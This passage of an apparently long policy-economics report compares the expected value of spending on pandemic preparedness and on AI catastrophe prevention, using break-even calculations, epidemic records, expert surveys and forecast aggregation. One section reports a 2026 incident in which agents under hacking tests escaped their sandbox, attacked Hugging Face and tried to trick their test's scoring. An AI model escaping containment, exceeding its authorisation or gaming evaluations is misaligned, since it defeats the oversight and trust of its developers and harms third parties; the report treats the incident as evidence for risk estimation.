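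AI spending has no equivalent fallback. Such a fallback needs a smaller version of the disaster that has happened often enough to give a rate, with measured losses, and a programme that reduces both the small version and the large one. Wastewater monitoring, for example, could detect an ordinary flu as well as an engineered one. No AI system has caused deaths on the scale of even a mild pandemic. Lesser AI failures do occur, but preventing them might do little about a system that escapes human control, so their frequency can't be used to estimate the frequency of a catastrophe. The case for AI spending therefore depends entirely on forecasts, which makes the sources of those forecasts matter far more for AI than for pandemics.

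### The break-even share for $10 billion

We can still ask how much an AI programme would have to achieve at each probability, and compare that with a pandemic programme of the same cost. With a VSL of $10 million, 340 million Americans, a period of ten years and no discounting, a programme that costs $10 billion must save 1,000 expected lives to break even. Each American pays about $29 for a 1-in-340,000 cut in the risk of death.

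A Covid-scale pandemic would kill 1.2 million Americans and has a 10 percent chance of arriving within the decade, so the expected toll is 120,000 deaths. To save 1,000 lives in expectation, the programme must remove about 0.8 percent of the risk.

Now suppose that an AI catastrophe would kill all 340 million people. If the chance of one over the decade is 1 percent, the expected death toll is 3.4 million, and the programme breaks even if it removes 0.03 percent of the risk. To break even, it must remove 0.3 percent of the risk if the chance is 0.1 percent, and 3 percent of the risk if the chance is 0.01 percent.

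The two programmes must be equally effective to break even when the expected deaths are equal, which happens at an AI risk of 120,000 / 340 million, or about 0.035 percent a decade (1 in 2,800). At a higher AI risk, AI spending can be less effective than pandemic spending and still break even, while at a lower risk it has to be more effective.

The VSL doesn't affect the crossover. If a life were worth $5 million, each programme would have to save 2,000 people and both required shares would double, but the crossover would stay at 0.035 percent. Willingness to pay determines whether either programme is worth its cost. Which of the two should get the next billion depends only on the expected deaths and how effectively the money would prevent them.

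The crossover also does not show when AI spending becomes the better use of money, because equal budgets may remove different shares of the two risks. If $10 billion removes ten times as large a share of pandemic risk as of AI risk, AI spending saves more lives only when the chance of AI catastrophe is above 0.35 percent a decade. If it removes thirty times as large a share, the threshold is about 1 percent. Someone who accepts Ord's estimate for AI could therefore still prefer to spend the next $10 billion on pandemics, if they think it would remove more than thirty times as large a share of pandemic risk as of AI risk.

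### The break-even share for 1 percent of GDP

One percent of American GDP a year comes to about $3 trillion over ten years. At $10 million a life, a programme of that size must save 300,000 people to break even.

| Risk over ten years | Expected American deaths | Share a $10 billion programme must remove | Share a $3 trillion programme must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-scale pandemic, 10% | 120,000 | 0.8% | more than all of it |
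| AI catastrophe, 1% | 3.4 million | 0.03% | 9% |
| AI catastrophe, 0.1% | 340,000 | 0.3% | 88% |
| AI catastrophe, 0.035% | 120,000 | 0.8% | more than all of it |
| AI catastrophe, 0.01% | 34,000 | 3% | more than all of it |

The case for the large programme depends much more on the probability of catastrophe. At a 1 percent risk, the programme must remove 9 percent of the danger, more than twice what the same money achieves on the baseline settings of the Jones model. At 0.1 percent, it must remove nearly all the danger, and below about 0.09 percent even complete success would not justify its cost. The $10 billion programme could in principle pay for itself at a risk of 1 in 340,000. Two people whose estimates of the danger from AI differ tenfold may therefore both support the small programme, but they are unlikely to agree about the large one.

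Counting only deaths, spending 1 percent of GDP on protection against Covid-scale pandemics fails the cost-benefit test however effective the protection is. Complete protection would save 120,000 expected lives a decade, worth $1.2 trillion, which justifies at most $120 billion a year, or 0.4 percent of GDP. A government that set its AI budget at the rate justified by pandemics of this size would not reach the sums Jones proposes, which require a much deadlier event or a much higher probability.

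An intermediate case gives AI the same $300 billion that Shulman and Thornley give pandemics. The spending would break even if it removed about 0.9 percent of a 1 percent risk, or about 9 percent of a 0.1 percent risk. Neither figure is absurd, but nobody has drawn up a $300 billion list of AI measures, and we can't tell from this arithmetic whether there are enough useful ones to fund.

### What the example leaves out

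Discounting would raise all the required shares. A rate of 7 percent a year roughly doubles what a programme has to achieve if the money is spent at the start and the benefit arrives after ten years. The increase is the same for both programmes, so the crossover doesn't change unless one danger is likely to arrive sooner than the other.

The example counts deaths from Covid-19 but leaves out lost output and illness. Using the $16 trillion estimate instead raises the expected loss from pandemics to $1.6 trillion a decade and the crossover to about 0.047 percent. But Covid-19 killed mostly older people, and counting each of its deaths as a third of an average one would lower the crossover to about 0.012 percent. Both changes are small compared with the disagreement over the probability of an AI catastrophe, for which estimates differ by factors of a hundred or more.

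This test also leaves out deaths abroad. Shulman and Thornley point out that cooperation could justify programmes that are too expensive for one country. For example, on their cautious assumptions, a $1 trillion measure that lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth only $646 billion to the United States, but a group of countries that shared the bill would gain from it.

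A more serious omission concerns how to value the loss of everyone. At $10 million each, 340 million American lives are worth $3,400 trillion. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) does a similar calculation and gets about $3,000 trillion, some four times its estimate of roughly $800 trillion for the present value of US output over the next 40 years. It concludes that adding up individual VSLs overstates what a society would pay when very many lives are at stake. It also cites research that put the VSL at $8.4 million but found that people would pay only about $447,000 to escape certain death, since they can't pay more than they have.

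Suppose we cap the loss from an AI catastrophe at $800 trillion. The $10 billion programme now has to remove 0.125 percent of a 1 percent risk, and the $3 trillion programme has to remove 38 percent of it. The crossover rises to 0.15 percent. The cap is hardly necessary for the small programme, because $29 per person for a tiny cut in risk is well within the range where the VSL applies. The large programme costs each person about $8,800, so the cap is a reasonable precaution there. It raises an already demanding requirement to one that few people would expect a research budget to meet.

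### Why the separate sums do not add up

So far this report has tested the two programmes separately. But when the sums are large, a government cannot work out what each danger is worth averting and then add the results, as the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed. Their article *Averting catastrophes* (2015), on choosing among threats such as bioterrorism, climate change and "megaviruses", found that a society should not necessarily avert every catastrophe, even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds its cost. In that article's model, catastrophes only reduced consumption, and their 2020 paper adds deaths.

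The 2020 model has two dangers. One is a sharp fall in everyone's consumption, as in a depression, and the other is a pandemic that kills a random part of the population and leaves the survivors' consumption unchanged. Willingness to pay is here a share of consumption, given up now and permanently to remove a danger altogether. If *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the shares for the two dangers taken separately, and *w*₁₂ is the share for removing both, then

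*w*₁₂ < *w*₁ + *w*₂ − *w*₁*w*₂

Removing both catastrophes is worth more than removing either one, but less than the combined value of removing each alone, however often they strike and however large they are.

In Martin and Pindyck's lower-risk calibration, a pandemic strikes every 50 years on average and kills about 4 percent of the population, roughly as the 1918 influenza did. Economic contractions strike every 13 years on average and cut consumption by about 12 percent. A life is worth seven times a person's lifetime consumption, and the satisfaction from an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the cube of consumption. Under these settings, people would give up about 10 percent of consumption to eliminate pandemics and about 23 percent to eliminate contractions. These sum to 33 percent, but the formula gives only about 28 percent for eliminating both.

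Two effects account for the difference. People who have already given up 23 percent of their consumption pay for the second protection out of the remaining 77 percent, so any given share is a smaller amount. They also need the second protection less, because the 10 percent for pandemics assumes that contractions still threaten, and people who may become poorer value avoiding another loss more. Martin and Pindyck call this "background risk", and in this calibration it accounts for about 40 percent of the pandemic figure. Once contractions are gone, removing pandemics is worth only about 6 percent of the remaining consumption, which is a little under 5 percent of the original. Adding this to the 23 percent gives a total of about 28 percent.

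Suppose that removing pandemics would cost 9 percent of consumption and removing contractions 22 percent. Each passes the cost-benefit test on its own, because its benefit exceeds its cost by about one percentage point. Doing both would cost 29 percent, because the 22 percent comes out of the remaining 91, but removing both is worth only 28 percent. The government should therefore fund only one. In the higher-risk calibration, removing pandemics alone is worth 18 percent and removing contractions alone 31 percent, but the formula gives about 38 percent for removing both, less than their sum of 49 percent.

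These pandemic figures are far above the 0.4 percent of GDP in the break-even example, mainly because the model's pandemic is much worse. A 4 percent death rate every 50 years causes more than twenty times as many expected deaths as one Covid-19 a century. Martin and Pindyck also test a lower value of life, two or three times lifetime consumption instead of seven, and still find that averting pandemics is worth 4 to 9 percent of consumption. They add that, according to several studies, large reductions in pandemic risk would cost much less.

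Martin and Pindyck do not model AI, but the first of their two effects would apply to it directly, since a government can spend the same income only once. The second might reverse. In their model, the other catastrophe leaves survivors poorer and therefore more anxious to avoid a pandemic, whereas an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody for pandemic protection to help. A 1 percent chance of extinction would therefore make pandemic protection worth about 1 percent less.

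Whether a government needs to test the two programmes together depends on the size of their budgets. Shulman and Thornley's pandemic items cost about 0.1 percent of GDP a year and their AI item about 0.003 percent. Paying for both out of one income creates an overlap equal to the product of the two shares. Here that is about $1 million a year, so a government can safely test the programmes one at a time. If it instead combined the 10 percent that Martin and Pindyck find for pandemics with the 15.8 percent in Jones's baseline for AI, the overlap would be about 1.6 percent of income, or more than $400 billion a year. A government that had accepted such a large pandemic budget would have to accept a smaller one for AI.

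## Historical frequencies for pandemics, contested forecasts for AI

The break-even comparison used a 10 percent chance per decade for a Covid-scale pandemic and a range of 0.01 to 1 percent for an AI catastrophe. Statisticians can calculate an annual chance of a pandemic from historians' estimates of deaths in hundreds of past epidemics. No AI catastrophe has happened, so researchers ask people what they expect instead.

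### From a list of epidemics to an annual chance

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, listed 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They stopped at 1945 because they wanted to know how diseases behave without vaccines and effective drugs, which ended many later epidemics. They had death tolls for 182 epidemics, knew that another 108 had each killed fewer than 10,000 people, and had only dates for the remaining 105.

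They measure an epidemic's intensity as deaths divided by the world's population and by the epidemic's length in years. The 1918 influenza killed about 32 million people in three years, or 5.7 per thousand people per year. Covid-19 killed about 3.5 million in its first 72 weeks, or 0.33 per thousand per year.

The next step is to fit a curve to the recorded intensities. For an epidemic that has already started, Marani and colleagues estimate the chance that it reaches an intensity of at least *i* as

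H(*i*) = 0.38 × (1 + 1.40 × (*i* − 0.001) / 0.0113)^(−0.71)

The 0.38 is the share of recorded epidemics that exceeded 0.001 deaths per thousand per year, or about 8,000 deaths a year in today's population. The exponent of −0.71 means that the chance falls slowly as epidemics get worse. Among severe epidemics, one twice as intense is only about 39 percent less likely. The formula gives a 0.35 percent chance that an epidemic reaches the 1918 intensity, or about one in 285.

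The annual chance also depends on how often epidemics start. If *n* epidemics start in a year, the chance that at least one reaches intensity *i* is 1 − (1 − H)^*n*. Marani and colleagues calculate this for every year and average it over 20-year periods. They put the annual chance of a 1918-like epidemic at 1.1 percent around 1918, which implies about three new epidemics a year. For 2000 to 2019, they put it at 0.25 percent, which implies about two new epidemics every three years. The average gap between 1918-like epidemics therefore grew from 91 years to 400.

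Epidemics as intense as Covid-19 occur on average every 59 years, which gives a chance of about 16 percent per decade, somewhat above the 10 percent in the break-even example. But people reduced Covid-19's toll by keeping apart. Marani and colleagues cite modelling in which an unchecked epidemic would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries. Epidemics of that intensity occur on average every 209 years, or about 5 percent per decade. Their widely quoted 38 percent chance of seeing a pandemic like Covid-19 in a lifetime refers to this unchecked version and assumes a lifetime of 100 years. The two estimates differ by a factor of three or four, which is small compared with the disagreement about AI.

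### Where the pandemic record runs out

The record is a weaker guide to the future than the narrow error ranges suggest. The range around the 400 years, 332 to 489, reflects errors in the historical death tolls but not the possibility that epidemics will start more often than they did from 2000 to 2019. Marani and colleagues think they may, because environmental change is bringing people into contact with more animal diseases. If new diseases emerge three times as often, which the researchers consider consistent with recent trends, a 1918-like epidemic would come every 127 years on average.

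A harder problem is that the curve falls slowly. When its exponent is between 0 and −1, the curve has no finite average, because rare, enormous epidemics add more to expected deaths than all the ordinary ones combined. The world's population caps deaths, so the expected number is finite, but it depends heavily on how far we trust the curve beyond the worst event in the data.

The expected loss depends heavily on how far we extend the fitted curve. Suppose each epidemic lasts a year. If we count any epidemic worse than 1918 as only matching 1918, expected deaths are about 350,000 a year worldwide. If we extend the curve to an epidemic that kills everyone within a year, they rise to about 1.7 million, so about four-fifths of the expected deaths come from pandemics worse than any in the data. The American share would be about 140,000 deaths per decade on the first assumption and 700,000 on the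 second. The AI risk at which a pandemic programme and an AI programme must be equally effective would be about 0.04 percent per decade on the first assumption and 0.2 percent on the second.

In a conference abstract from the same year, Marani and colleagues extend the curve to a pandemic that kills most of the world's population, and estimate that one would occur at least once every 12,000 years on average, or about a 0.08 percent chance per decade. Such a pandemic would be some 90 times as intense as 1918, so there are no data to test the estimate, which also covers only natural diseases. Engineered pandemics have no frequency record either, and Ord's 0.3 percent per decade for them is his own judgement. The evidence about pandemics is therefore strong for events like Covid-19 and fair for events like 1918, but for the catastrophes that most resemble the AI case it is nearly as speculative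 as the evidence about AI.

### What AI researchers say in surveys

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned published AI researchers since 2016. It collected answers to its latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading outlets in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 responses remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

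The survey asked for the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median of 5 percent for the 2023 round. In 2019 another team asked 296 researchers a similar question, about the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from AI that matches people. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports their median as 2 percent. The questions and samples differ, so the rise from 2 to 10 percent shows growing concern but doesn't measure it precisely.

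None of these figures can serve directly as the *p* in a cost-benefit test. The general question has no deadline. The 10 percent is about 1 percent per decade if it covers a century, and about 3.5 percent per decade if it covers 30 years. The question also combines extinction with a loss of power that might kill nobody, and the VSL applies only to deaths. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause extinction, stresses that even a catastrophe that killed billions would fall short of extinction, and that a probability of extinction means little without its time span and assumptions.

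Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the same survey, Portfolio reports, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of every occupation, the date moved to 2098, and AI Impacts' researchers don't fully understand why. The two questions describe roughly the same thing, yet the answers are 56 years apart, so answers about extinction probably depend on wording as well.

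The survey's estimates could be too high or too low. AI Impacts thinks the sample has too few researchers from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less. Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* lists some common biases in such estimates, including a tendency to overstate very small probabilities. It also quotes critics of the 2023 survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who objected that many of its questions came from an "existential-risk perspective". In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also cites, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. That result is compatible with the survey's, because someone can worry most about disinformation and still think extinction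 has a 10 percent chance.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the survey's question. Their answers match the human median, but this is weak confirmation because the models learned from text in which people discuss such estimates.

### Forecasts with a deadline and a death toll

The Forecasting Research Institute asks questions that are more useful for setting a budget. In one round, *Wave 2* (2025), its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and staff of policy think tanks.

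The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a panel's forecasts, made in May and June 2026, of the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within a five-year period. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert forecast is 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the forecasts are 1, 5 and 10 percent for the same years. With rapid progress, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI.

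An earlier tournament by the same institute put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3 percent, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, is now involved in a project that has AI systems make forecasts. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that these systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5 percent by 2030 and below 5 percent by 2050.

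Individual insiders give much higher estimates. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 percent (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50 percent with no deadline, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent within three years if nobody regulates or slows development. Irving spoke in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade says that it approached people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. These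 estimates show what some well-informed people believe, but not how common such beliefs are.

The table converts the dated forecasts into a chance per decade, assuming that the risk is the same every year.

| Event | Source | Stated chance | Chance per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic as intense as Covid-19 | Marani and colleagues | once in 59 years | 16% |
| Epidemic as intense as 1918 | Marani and colleagues | once in 400 years | 2.5% |
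| Natural pandemic that kills most people | Marani and colleagues | at least once in 12,000 years | at least 0.08% |
| AI kills over 10% of people, slow progress | Forecasting Research Institute | 1% by 2050 | 0.4% |
| AI kills over 10% of people, rapid progress | Forecasting Research Institute | 5% by 2050 | 2.1% |
| AI kills about a billion people | Harford | under 5% by 2050 | under 2.1% |
| Human extinction from AI | IDM | near 3% this century | 0.4% |
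| Human extinction from AI, Hubinger's estimate | Los Angeles Times | over 10% within a decade | over 10% |

All the extinction forecasts are well above 0.035 percent per decade, the crossover in the break-even example, which assumed that everyone dies. If an AI catastrophe killed only a tenth of Americans, the crossover would be about 0.35 percent, and the slow-progress forecast would barely exceed it.

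Extending the curve fitted by Marani and colleagues suggests that a natural epidemic of the same size, killing 10 percent of humanity, would occur about every 1,000 years if the deaths took five years and about every 3,000 years if they took one. That is a chance of 0.3 to 1 percent per decade, close to the slow-progress forecast for AI. Much of the apparent gap between a well-measured pandemic risk and a speculative AI risk comes from comparing disasters of different sizes.

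The size of the harm matters just as much when a forecast defines "catastrophe" broadly. Saeri (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, with 187 co-authors, reports on 272 experts who rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three anonymous rounds and judged 18 of them more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. According to IDM, the threshold for a catastrophe was a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A loss of $100 billion is less than a hundredth of the $16 trillion that Shulman and Thornley used for Covid-19. Entering that 10 percent into a formula that assumes everyone dies would enormously overstate the benefit of prevention.

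### Are such probabilities good enough for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a probability has no authority of its own. If someone predicted an 80 percent chance that aliens will land within ten years, we would ask for the evidence. People trust numerical risks because most of them come from a tested method, but a forecast of AI extinction may be only a guess. They also argue that a government must be able to justify costly policies to the public, and that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

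They republished the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a new introduction in which they call today's estimates no more rigorous than those of 2024. They also narrow their claim there. Narayanan advises the LEAP panel and considers it extremely valuable, so he doesn't object to forecasting in general, and they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone.

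An employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus answered them in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, arguing that numerical forecasts, unlike vague warnings, let people check afterwards who predicted AI progress well. This is a good argument for forecasts that resolve soon, such as when a model will pass a given test. It is weaker for extinction, because accuracy about the next benchmark may not carry over to an event that nobody could score afterwards.

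In another reply, a reader of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter where Narayanan and Kapoor published the essay, asks how they can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary or would even increase the risk if the forecasts are unreliable. Not knowing *p* doesn't make it zero. A government that spends nothing on AI safety also acts on a belief about *p*, since it implicitly judges that no available measure is worth its cost.

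One way around the dispute is to work out first which probabilities would change a decision, as a risk analyst suggested in the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter. The break-even comparison already gives these thresholds, and the threshold for the $10 billion programme is about 300 times lower than the one for spending 1 percent of GDP. The objection by Narayanan and Kapoor therefore has little force against small programmes but a lot against large ones. Anyone who wants to spend 1 percent of GDP needs to persuade people that the risk is not ten times lower than the forecasters say, and no existing method can establish that.

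### The Hugging Face attack as a precursor

Lesser AI failures might supply the record that AI catastrophes lack, much as small epidemics help in estimating the risk of large ones. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. SMARTmania reports that they found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them and to trick it.

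AI agents have cooperated on an attack that their developers had not authorised. Two years earlier, a sceptic could have said that nobody had seen this happen. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* considers the risk of extinction impossible to quantify, but treats the attack as a glimpse of what people fear.

But an analyst can't estimate the frequency of AI catastrophes from one attack, or even a dozen, the way they can estimate the frequency of pandemics from 395 epidemics. They would need to know how many hours agents had run without incident, and have some reason to think that whatever leads agents to break into a company could also lead them to kill large numbers of people. Many experts doubt the last point. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also trained in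 microbiology, argues that an AI system trying to make a deadly virus would probably fail, because every ingredient, temperature and step has to be right.

The attack can still change a probability estimate, even though it doesn't provide a frequency. Suppose a government considers it equally likely that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5 percent per decade or 0.01 percent. If it thinks such an attack is three times as likely in the first case, the probability it assigns to that case should rise from 50 to 75 percent, and its overall risk estimate from about 2.5 to 3.8 percent. Under that assumption, the attack can never raise the estimate by more than a factor of three. A sceptic who expected agents in a hacking test to hack whether or not AI will ever be dangerous should not change their estimate.

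More serious incidents may follow. In the Forecasting Research Institute's May and June survey, conducted before the attack, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. A series of such events could one day support a frequency estimate like those for epidemics. But the forecasters mostly expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, so the estimate would apply more to those than to AI systems that escape human control.

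### Two forecasters and one budget

Until there is better evidence, a government has to make one decision from conflicting forecasts. If it maximises expected value, it needs only the average probability, however much the forecasters disagree.

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone at 0.01 percent over ten years and another puts it at 5 percent. A government that thinks each is equally likely to be right should use the simple average, 2.505 percent, because expected deaths average the same way. Among 340 million Americans, expected deaths are 34,000 under the first forecast and 17 million under the second. The average is about 8.5 million, or 2.505 percent of the population.

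The lower forecast hardly affects the result. If the first forecaster changed 0.01 percent to zero, the average would fall only to 2.5 percent. The result depends mainly on how much confidence the second forecaster deserves. If the government gives the 5 percent forecast a 10 percent chance of being right, the weighted average is about 0.5 percent. If it gives that forecast only a 1-in-200 chance, the weighted average is 0.035 percent, which is the crossover. Other things being equal, a government should prefer the pandemic programme only if it is more than 99.5 percent sure that the second forecaster is wrong.

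Some forecasters reject the simple average because one extreme answer can dominate it. They use the geometric mean of the odds instead, which for two forecasts is the square root of the product of their odds. The two forecasts here have odds of about 0.0001 and 0.0526, whose geometric mean is 0.0023. That is a probability of about 0.23 percent, less than a tenth of the simple average. In the forum discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, a contributor calls the geometric mean of odds a sound default but accepts that there is a reasonable argument for the simple average.

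Whether to combine the forecasts with a geometric mean or a simple average depends on why the forecasters disagree. If both are making noisy estimates of the same number from the same evidence, and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean is the better estimate. If they hold incompatible theories of how AI works, and one of them is correct, the simple average is right. The second case fits AI better, since one side expects advanced systems to resist control and the other doesn't.

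The choice of average matters only for large budgets. The $10 billion programme has to remove 0.012 percent of the risk at the simple average and 0.13 percent at the geometric mean, and a government could reasonably hope for either. Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years has to remove 3.5 percent of the risk at the simple average and 38 percent at the geometric mean.

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates gives a best estimate of the risk of about 1.6 percent, but he argues that averages mislead when a forecast multiplies several steps whose probabilities could each be wrong by orders of magnitude. Most combinations then give a low risk and a few give a very high one, and he concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent. That may be true, but a government can still base its budget on the average, just as people insure their houses although most houses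 never burn down. The lopsided distribution matters if the government can find out whether the risk is high or low before it spends the money.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half of the total variation in their forecasts about AI. The other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty, so choosing the best forecaster would still leave much of the uncertainty.

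### When the probability itself is uncertain

Many people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, even when their best guess at the odds is the same. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, and it gives a government a reason to depart from the average. Lashkari suggests applying an extreme form of it to Jones's model:

choose *a* to maximise the smallest value, over all π in Π, of π(*a*) × u_EC(*a*) + (1 − π(*a*)) × u_N(*a*)

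Here *a* is the action, such as an amount of safety spending, and π(*a*) is the probability of catastrophe given that action. u_EC and u_N are people's satisfaction if the catastrophe happens and if it doesn't, and Π is the set of probabilities the government considers possible. For each action, the government assumes the worst probability in the set, and it picks the action with the best worst case.

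With the two forecasters, the worst case is always 5 percent, so the government acts as if the second forecaster were certainly right. Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years is then justified if it removes at least 1.8 percent of the risk, half of what the simple average requires.

The same rule can also reduce spending to nothing. Suppose the government is unsure whether safety research works, and the set of possibilities it considers includes one where the money has no effect on the risk. The worst case at any budget is then a 5 percent risk and useless research. Each dollar spent makes people poorer without lowering the risk, so the best budget is zero. Ambiguity about whether the research works therefore lowers spending, while ambiguity about the danger raises it. AI safety involves a lot of both, so ambiguity aversion doesn't clearly favour a large budget, although its advocates sometimes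 assume it does.

Even ambiguity about the danger alone has a large effect on willingness to pay only if a programme removes a fixed share of the risk. In that case, raising the starting risk from 2.5 to 5 percent doubles the programme's value, because the same share of a bigger risk saves more lives. If the programme instead lowers each person's risk of death by a fixed amount, say 0.01 percentage points, the same change raises willingness to pay by less than 3 percent. This small increase is what economists call the "dead anyway" effect, in which people pay slightly more because they are less likely to be alive to spend the money they keep. Forecasts of *p* cannot show whether AI safety research removes a fixed share of the risk, because that depends on how effective the research is.

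Under the worst-case rule, the government must also decide which forecasts to include. If it includes the 70 percent that Williams reportedly gave, that forecast alone determines the budget. A government that followed the rule for AI would also have to follow it for engineered pandemics, which would raise that budget too. EPA's remark about severe harms of very uncertain probability supports a modest premium for ambiguity, but not a budget set by the highest forecast.

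### Spending now or waiting to learn

In Jones's model, the government makes one decision, before it learns anything more. Lashkari proposes a version with many decisions, citing work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024). In each period society chooses how intensively to use AI and how much to spend on safety, and both choices affect what it knows when it chooses again.

Waiting has value because a government can still use unspent money for something else. Suppose the two forecasters are equally likely to be right, and a programme costing $3 trillion would remove 10 percent of the risk. If the second forecaster is right, the programme saves 1.7 million expected lives, worth $17 trillion at $10 million each. If the first is right, the programme saves 3,400, worth $34 billion, and wastes almost all the money. Starting now has an expected net benefit of about $5.5 trillion.

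If the government knew it would soon learn which forecaster was right, it could wait and spend only if it was the second. The expected net benefit would be $7 trillion if the delay caused no loss. But a catastrophe might happen while the government waits, and extinction can't be reversed. If the risk is spread evenly over ten years, each year of delay loses a tenth of the benefit, and waiting stops being worthwhile after about 21 months.

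A small programme justifies much less waiting. If $10 billion removes 0.1 percent of the risk, waiting can save the government at most about $5 billion in expectation, while a year's delay costs it about $8.5 billion. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the government will learn the answer within about seven months.

AI Impacts has run its surveys since 2016, and its respondents still disagree widely. A government that expects the disagreement to last for years gains nothing by delaying either programme, and has to decide using the average forecast it has now. It can also spend money on learning more, by testing AI systems and investigating incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. If a few billion dollars spent on tests showed within a year that the first forecaster was right, the government would avoid a $3 trillion mistake. A calculation that counts only the risk a programme removes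 leaves out that benefit.

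## What a dollar buys: tests of pandemic and AI countermeasures

A government that had settled on a probability for an AI catastrophe would still need to know how much of the risk its money can remove. In Jones's model that share is a guess, and his whole budget depends on it. Pandemics look like the easier case, since people have used vaccines and distancing against real outbreaks. To justify a budget, though, a countermeasure has to reduce deaths in an actual catastrophe, and more public money has to produce more of it or deliver it sooner. For pandemics, there is better evidence that countermeasures work than that more public spending on them would reduce deaths, and for AI there is almost no evidence from outside the laboratory.

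### Vaccine factories built in advance

It took about two years from the discovery of Covid-19 to produce enough vaccine for 70 percent of the world's population. Companies spent most of that time expanding production, not inventing vaccines or getting them approved. In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) estimated the value of building vaccine factories before the next pandemic.

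Their programme pays for factories that can make 24 billion courses of vaccine a year, where a course is all the doses one person needs. The factories cost $60 billion, an average of $2.50 per course of yearly capacity. About 8 percent of the equipment wears out each year, and replacing it costs $5 billion annually. Between pandemics, the owners rent the factories out to make ordinary vaccines, which the economists assume recovers 70 percent of the cost. With this capacity, the world could vaccinate 70 percent of its population within six months, about seven months sooner than if it started building when the pandemic began.

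To value those seven months, Glennerster and colleagues use a corrected version of Marani and colleagues' epidemic record. They put the chance of a pandemic at least as severe as Covid-19 at about 1 percent a year. They value a life at $1.3 million, a global average, and add lost output and schooling. On these figures, the next pandemic at least half as intense as Covid-19 has an expected cost of $8.4 trillion in today's money. Vaccination would avert $246 billion of that if the world waited to build factories, and $785 billion if it already had them. The programme therefore adds $539 billion of benefit for $35 billion of extra cost, or about $15 for every dollar.

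Dividing these benefits by the $8.4 trillion expected loss shows that vaccination averts about 3 percent of the loss without the factories and about 9 percent with them. The programme therefore averts a further 6 percent, and it would break even at 0.4 percent. Because this margin is so wide, the economists had to divide the probability of a pandemic by 20, or the share of the harm that vaccines can prevent by 17, to make the programme worse than waiting. No positive value of a statistical life (VSL) was low enough to do so, because the lost output and schooling justify the programme without counting any deaths.

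The case also doesn't depend on extreme pandemics. Glennerster and colleagues estimate a net gain of $504 billion while excluding anything worse than the highest estimate for the 1918 influenza, 100 million deaths. Removing that limit raises the net gain to about $1.26 trillion.

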